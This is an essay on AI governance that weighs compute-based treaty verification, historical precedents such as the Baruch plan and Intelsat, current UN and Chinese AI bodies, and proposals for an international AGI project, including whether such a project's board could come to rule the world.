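*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes more of the recent gains in AI to better algorithms than to computing power. A treaty that limits only computing power could therefore miss important advances, although computing power has looked like the easiest thing to limit because large data centres are hard to conceal. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies.

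About 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at typical efficiency. They would use a little over ten megawatts, roughly a hundredth of what a one-gigawatt AI site uses. In an industrial city, inspectors could easily overlook a building housing the chips.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replies there that it depends on how much the most dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models, and Nesov guesses that the strongest ones took more. Another commenter draws the practical conclusion that covert projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long.

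Limits based on measures other than computing power also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss this way. Loss does not reflect the later stage, in which developers train a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so they could make a model much more capable without crossing the limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and what a company uses its computing power for. These measures are closer to what governments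 worry about, but governments could not check any of them by satellite.

Hidden projects would still face a serious handicap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improved algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers also need computing power to discover better algorithms. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accounts for growth in computing power for experiments and estimates that AI itself is responsible for less than half of the company's recent speed-up, compared with METR's figure of 80%. He argues that this favours rules that restrict computing power for research as well as for training.

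In one model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments. By that formula, a hidden project with equally good researchers and a hundredth of the computing power would advance about an eighth as fast. If everyone else had paused, it would need about eight years to gain a lead equal to one year of progress at normal speed, which would give spies and informers a long time to find it. The project would move faster if it could steal or download better algorithms, so an agreement that limited computing power but let everyone publish new methods would gradually make cheating easier.

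## How international institutions have been rebuilt, and designs for governing advanced AI

An agreement to limit AI would need an organisation to register chips, send inspectors and decide how to respond to violations. No international body has those powers over AI. But governments have built and rebuilt international institutions several times since 1815, and that record gives some idea of how fast they can do it and how much authority they will hand over.

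### Settlements after great wars

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares the settlements that followed major wars. The main winner is usually stronger just after the war than it will be later, because other countries are about to recover. It can dominate them, leave them alone, or create institutions that limit every country, including itself. Ikenberry argues that the last choice can benefit the winner, which gives up some freedom while it is strong in return for rules that still suit it once its lead has shrunk. Weaker states accept the rules because they get some assurance that the winner will neither bully nor abandon them.

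In 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised to meet regularly and to act together if France threatened the peace again. They appointed no permanent staff, and each kept its right to go to war. Even so, the great powers avoided war with one another for almost forty years.

The victors of 1918 went further by creating the League of Nations, which had a permanent secretariat and whose members promised to try arbitration or the League's council before going to war. But most of its important decisions required unanimity, and the US Senate refused to let the United States join.

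States gave up the most autonomy in 1945, when they signed the United Nations Charter. It forbids members to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it obliges them to carry out the council's decisions. Five states kept a veto, so they could block most limits on themselves. Delegates finished the Charter in two months at San Francisco, but American officials had been planning it for years and the great powers had settled much of the outline in 1944.

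### Telegraphs, coal and steel

In the early 1850s many European telegraph lines stopped at the border. A clerk wrote out each message and handed it to a colleague from the next country, who keyed it in again. Governments first fixed this through regional agreements, and in 1865 twenty of them founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris. They adopted a common system of charges and the Morse instrument for international lines, but each could still stop any telegram it thought endangered the state. Britain joined only in 1871, after its government bought out the private companies that ran its telegraphs.

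Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that relies partly on conversations with language models, finds that technical unions like this one adopted majority voting early. Governments accepted being outvoted because the unions had narrow powers and were run by technical experts, who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did.

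European integration went much deeper. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. Within a year, six countries had signed a treaty to create the authority, which could tax producers directly and give them binding orders. The same six governments then signed a treaty for a joint European army, but the French parliament blocked it in 1954. Members of the European Union now decide many questions by a qualified majority, which usually means 55% of the members with 65% of the population. They still require unanimity for taxes and security.

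| Institution | Trigger | Speed | What members gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power meetings, 1815 | Napoleonic Wars | About 19 months after Napoleon's first abdication | Very little beyond a promise to consult |
| League of Nations, 1920 | First World War | 14 months after the armistice | The right to go to war without trying other means first |
| United Nations, 1945 | Second World War | Within two months of Japan's surrender, after years of planning | The right to use force, with exceptions |
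| International Telegraph Union, 1865 | Slow, costly messages | About 20 years after the first public lines | Freedom to set their own technical rules and charges |
| European Coal and Steel Community, 1952 | Fear of a revived Germany | Two years after the proposal | Control over two industries |

### Whether deep change needs a catastrophe

In this small sample, governments limited their right to make war only after enormous wars. They gave up narrower powers in peacetime, although the European case is a weak example of this because it began five years after Germany surrendered.

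Other cases suggest that a clear warning can be enough. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the cuts for everyone, including those who vote against. The sacrifice was small, though, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. The near miss of the Cuban missile crisis also helped to produce the 1963 treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed ten months after the crisis.

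An upheaval also doesn't determine what replaces the old order. Vergerio (2021), in *Beyond the Nation-State*, writes that as European empires broke up after 1945, many African and Caribbean leaders wanted federations rather than separate nation-states. In French Africa, some proposed a multinational union with shared citizenship, but the French government did not want to share its resources with so many more citizens. In the English-speaking colonies, leaders could not agree on how much power to give the centre. The upheaval did change the kind of political unit across much of the world, replacing empires with dozens of new sovereign states.

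### The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

The closest thing to a precedent for controlling AGI is the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. A committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wrote the first version, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the reasoning. They thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions.

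The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Uranium enrichment by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intent. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would not gain a monopoly.

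Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. Neither side wanted to go first. The American order would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of the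 year, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's demand on the veto gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse. Some historians think a more generous offer might have had a chance, although Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and even the milder first version of the plan would have put foreign managers inside a closed dictatorship.

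The system that followed was much weaker than the one Baruch proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that states still own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most members promise not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The agency at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger inspection agreement, which governments can choose to accept. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The agency can refer a serious breach to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

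President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine now. Inspections deserve some of the credit, although many countries did without the bomb because the United States or the Soviet Union protected or pressured them.

AI resembles atomic energy in that the same equipment has both safe and dangerous uses, so international ownership appeals to some people again. Countries would find it just as difficult to agree on the order of concessions. A leading country would want controls in place before it gave up its lead, while a country close behind would fear that the controls would keep it behind. AI would also be harder to govern than atomic energy in one respect, because an authority could own every large data centre and still be unable to control a model that people had already copied.

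### Intelsat and the value of a temporary deal

The United States got a better result with communications satellites, partly because it postponed the hardest arguments. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built a worldwide satellite system alone in the early 1960s. But it wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the space race and gain goodwill in developing countries, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a system that served only rich countries.

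The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement creating Intelsat in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. A private American company, COMSAT, managed it. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States about 60%. New members could never hold more than 17% in total, so the American share stayed above half.

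For important decisions, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If members still hadn't agreed on the budget, contracts or launches after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the Europeans could no longer block a decision by themselves.

The European governments accepted American control of Intelsat because they had no rival technology and because the agreement required renegotiation later, when they expected to be stronger. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management away from COMSAT. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after cables and regional satellites had taken much of its business.

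Forethought finds the model promising for AGI because it combined speed, American leadership and some real influence for allies. It also suggests that allies could bargain harder this time, since American developers need Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. But that advantage might end once the United States had enough chips or could make its own.

The American promise to renegotiate was believable partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States also needed its partners to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. A country whose lead in AGI was growing would need its partners less each year, so it would have less reason to honour such a promise.

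### The bodies that exist at the end of 2026

Existing international AI bodies have far less power than Intelsat did. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report from the panel each year, so the panel can tell governments what the evidence shows but not what to do.

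The United States objected when the assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The panel has no power to take that authority, but its findings could affect what other governments demand.

The panel's preliminary report, published in July, described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may not have clear evidence until it is too late. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. If the panel is right about timing, waiting for a disaster to create political will is an especially poor strategy for AI.

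Governments, companies and researchers discussed the report at the first dialogue in Geneva that month. The next will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those understandings would contribute to a UN review of digital policy the following September.

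China is building an organisation outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it. The number of founding members has since risen to 38, and in November China became the first to ratify the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

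WAICO is meant to help members get AI technology, train people and coordinate standards. It covers only civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks it might eventually produce binding rules, whereas the UN bodies cannot. Its council will try to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

Magliveras worries that a few members could control the organization early on, but his figures exaggerate the danger. He calculates that 13 of 29 members could carry a decision, but it would take 14, because the quorum is two thirds of the members, or 20, and a decision needs two thirds of the votes. He also says that a single vote could be enough if there were only three members. Two members would then form a quorum, and one vote would carry a decision only if the other member abstained. The larger obstacle is that the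 United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not a member.

Several Western and Asian governments also have institutes that test AI models. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed an international network of these institutes in 2024. The network, which does not include China, has compared testing methods and run joint exercises. It dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025 and now describes itself as a group for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. It has technical expertise that the UN dialogue lacks, but it cannot stop a release or make a company hand over a model.

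### An inspectorate, a joint project or a club

Proposals for stronger institutions differ mainly in whether states would stop building more powerful AI, build it together, or build it separately within a group of friendly states.

In the first kind, an inspectorate would enforce a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The coalition would not restrict current, safe uses of AI.

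The ban on research is meant to prevent better algorithms from reducing the need for computing power. But it would require governments to police what scientists study, which nuclear inspectors do not do. The computing limit would also be hard to monitor. At the efficiency of current large training runs, about 80 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year, and they would fit in an ordinary server room. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Their case depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods, but a government that thought the danger small would not accept limits this strict.

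A joint project would build AGI under shared control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases its design on Intelsat. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The paper argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and from preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A monopoly would let the developers slow down without losing to a rival.

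With 52%, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Its partners would have influence only over decisions that needed a larger majority, where they could block American proposals but not pass their own. The list of decisions that need a larger majority would therefore matter more than the exact shares.

The American government prefers a club of states with few shared restrictions. In June 2026 it rejected global AI governance at a meeting of Pax Silica, its partnership on AI and technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, who presented the American position, urged governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity. Such a club can form quickly because its members give up little. It could help them trade chips and compete with China, but it gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous AI project, especially an American one.

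### Why the first AGI project might come to rule

Most of these designs assume that states would control the institution. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers whether the project itself could become the world's government without anyone planning it.

The argument starts with an AGI's developers, who have to decide whom it should obey when its instructions are unclear and who may change those instructions. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems far more capable than anything outside the project. It might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a rival. Unless others intervened quickly, the board would decide what happened next, and nobody could make it share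 the technology or return power to governments.

A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its government starts with far more force and can take it over. A project run by one government has no higher authority over it, but other countries might threaten war or withhold chip-making machines until it shared its models. A group of governments would be the hardest to stop, because it would have more force, fewer potential enemies and perhaps control of the whole chip supply chain.

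Forethought nevertheless prefers a project led by several governments. An AGI built by a company might obey the company's chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. Even if corporate governance worked perfectly, it would give political power to the largest shareholders. Governments have more experience of limiting power and more right to exercise it. If several shared control, the others could resist one that turned authoritarian.

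The note's own reasoning implies that adding governments makes the project more likely to become a world government, though it makes that government less likely to be a dictatorship. Forethought says only that these features become more desirable if one takes the scenario seriously, not that they are best overall. Someone who thought the scenario very unlikely, or who feared any world government, could reasonably prefer several competing projects.

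Much of the case depends on the speed of progress. If other developers could copy the project's work within months, or if nuclear weapons still deterred it, the board would be powerful without ruling the world. The note also assumes that developers can make AGI obey the board, and if they can't, the distribution of votes on the board hardly matters.

The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's was. Nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, and people might do it better later with AI's help. But members would have to renegotiate after the project had become much stronger, and a country that controlled the computers could refuse. A treaty deadline would therefore need physical safeguards. If members held separate parts of the model weights and hosted different data centres, none could run the system alone after the agreement expired. The planners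 of 1946 had a similar idea when they proposed spreading atomic plants among countries.

### Votes and population growth

Forethought rejects giving each country one vote because this would favour small countries. It estimates that around 100 countries would have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. The true number among UN members is closer to 60, since a country would need a population below about 3.4 million, but the imbalance would still be very large.

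Giving each person one vote also fails, because a country with AGI might be able to create digital citizens, or raise children very quickly with artificial wombs and robot carers. Suppose a coalition has a billion people, 70 million of them in one member country. If that country doubled its population every year while the others stayed the same, after four years it would have 1.12 billion people, against 930 million in the other countries combined. It would have taken control of the project without breaking a rule, so every other member would have a reason to expand its own population first.

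The proposed answer is to give larger countries more votes at the start and then fix every country's share. The member in the example could still create any number of citizens, but its share would stay at 7%, so they would not bring it more power.

Forethought accepts that fixed vote shares go out of date. Before 1832, Old Sarum had hardly any voters but sent two members to the British parliament, while the growing city of Manchester had no members of its own. If a country's population grew sixteenfold for ordinary reasons, each citizen would end up with a sixteenth of their original influence. Member countries could revise the shares at each renegotiation, but they would first have to agree on whether a thousand copies of one digital mind count as a thousand people.

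Large countries are used to weighted votes in financial organisations. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important changes need 85% of the votes, and only the United States can block them alone. ITER, an international fusion project, also uses weighted votes, and its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. Countries that oppose each other can therefore share control of an expensive technology, at least when it offers no quick military advantage.

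### Leaving out the non-democracies

Forethought would limit control of the project to democracies. One reason is that the United States would probably refuse to hand so much power to a global body, and pressing for one might lead it to build AGI alone. Another is that authoritarian rule has less support in the countries most likely to join. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the likely member countries.

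The survey only weakly supports this boundary. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 85% of Indians approved of at least one of those forms of rule, yet India holds competitive elections. The coalition would have to choose whether to judge countries by their institutions or by their citizens' opinions. It would also need a rule for a member that stopped being democratic, because that member would otherwise keep its share of the fixed votes.

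The note also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving from a dictator to a coalition of democracies. Going from one person to 100 million takes eight tenfold increases, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more. But this way of counting has the strange result that an oligarchy of 10,000 people would already provide half of the gain from one person to 100 million. It also captures little of what the excluded people, who would be most of humanity, would lose.

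Excluding China and Russia creates a more immediate danger. Both have nuclear weapons, and either might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project before it succeeded. Forethought recognises this and wants the project to give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Yet the scenario assumes the project will soon be too powerful for anyone to resist, which is when its promises would be least credible. Outsiders would need something they could keep, such as computers on their own soil or a share in physical control of the project's chips.

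Including them also has drawbacks. An authoritarian government could use its vote to block protections for dissidents, and its spies would have easier access to the project. A compromise would keep development among democracies but give China a role in inspection and a veto over a short list of actions, such as disarming another state. That would resemble the bargain of 1945, when the great powers joined the United Nations because each could block the actions it feared most.

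### The older argument over a world state

People argued about world government long before anyone proposed an AGI project. In a 1795 essay on how to achieve lasting peace, Immanuel Kant preferred a voluntary federation of free states to a single state ruling everyone. He thought laws lose their force as a government grows larger, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

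The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in a 2003 article, *Why a World State is Inevitable*, that two pressures push states towards a world state. People and groups struggle for recognition as equals, and war and weapons tend to become more destructive while states have no common authority. In Wendt's account, states first form a society with shared rules, then move to collective defence, and finally to a common monopoly on legitimate force. He guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years, and thought local governments and national cultures could survive.

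Critics replied that people can resist or reverse such a process, and the collapse of so many federations supports them. Wendt's mechanism also depends on unrecognised groups being able to cause trouble. He thought a world empire would be unstable because the people it dominated would keep fighting for recognition. A government with automated police and no need for anyone's labour might be able to ignore them indefinitely. Advanced AI could therefore make a world state more likely while removing Wendt's main reason to expect a fair one.

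Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, "singleton", for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or a set of rules so well enforced that nobody could break them. It could end arms races and prevent anyone from using a catastrophic weapon. But it would have no outside competitor to correct its mistakes, so a bad one might last for a long time.

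Kant feared that a world government would become despotic, and he expected it to collapse because distance and size would weaken it. Collapse now looks less likely than despotism, since AI could let one office read every report and supervise every official. People living under a world government would also have nowhere to flee. French Protestants could escape to England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic in the 1680s only because Louis XIV did not rule those countries. Nor would a world government have any rivals, and the economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that the example of richer and freer rivals had undermined the beliefs of totalitarian leaders.

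A world federation could preserve some of the benefit of having many countries by letting people move between provinces with different laws. The Holy Roman Empire similarly divided authority, but its emperor could rarely impose his will on the larger principalities, which had their own armies and revenues. Provinces under a world government would be as hard to coerce only if they kept some means of resisting it, such as control over part of the computing power it ran on.
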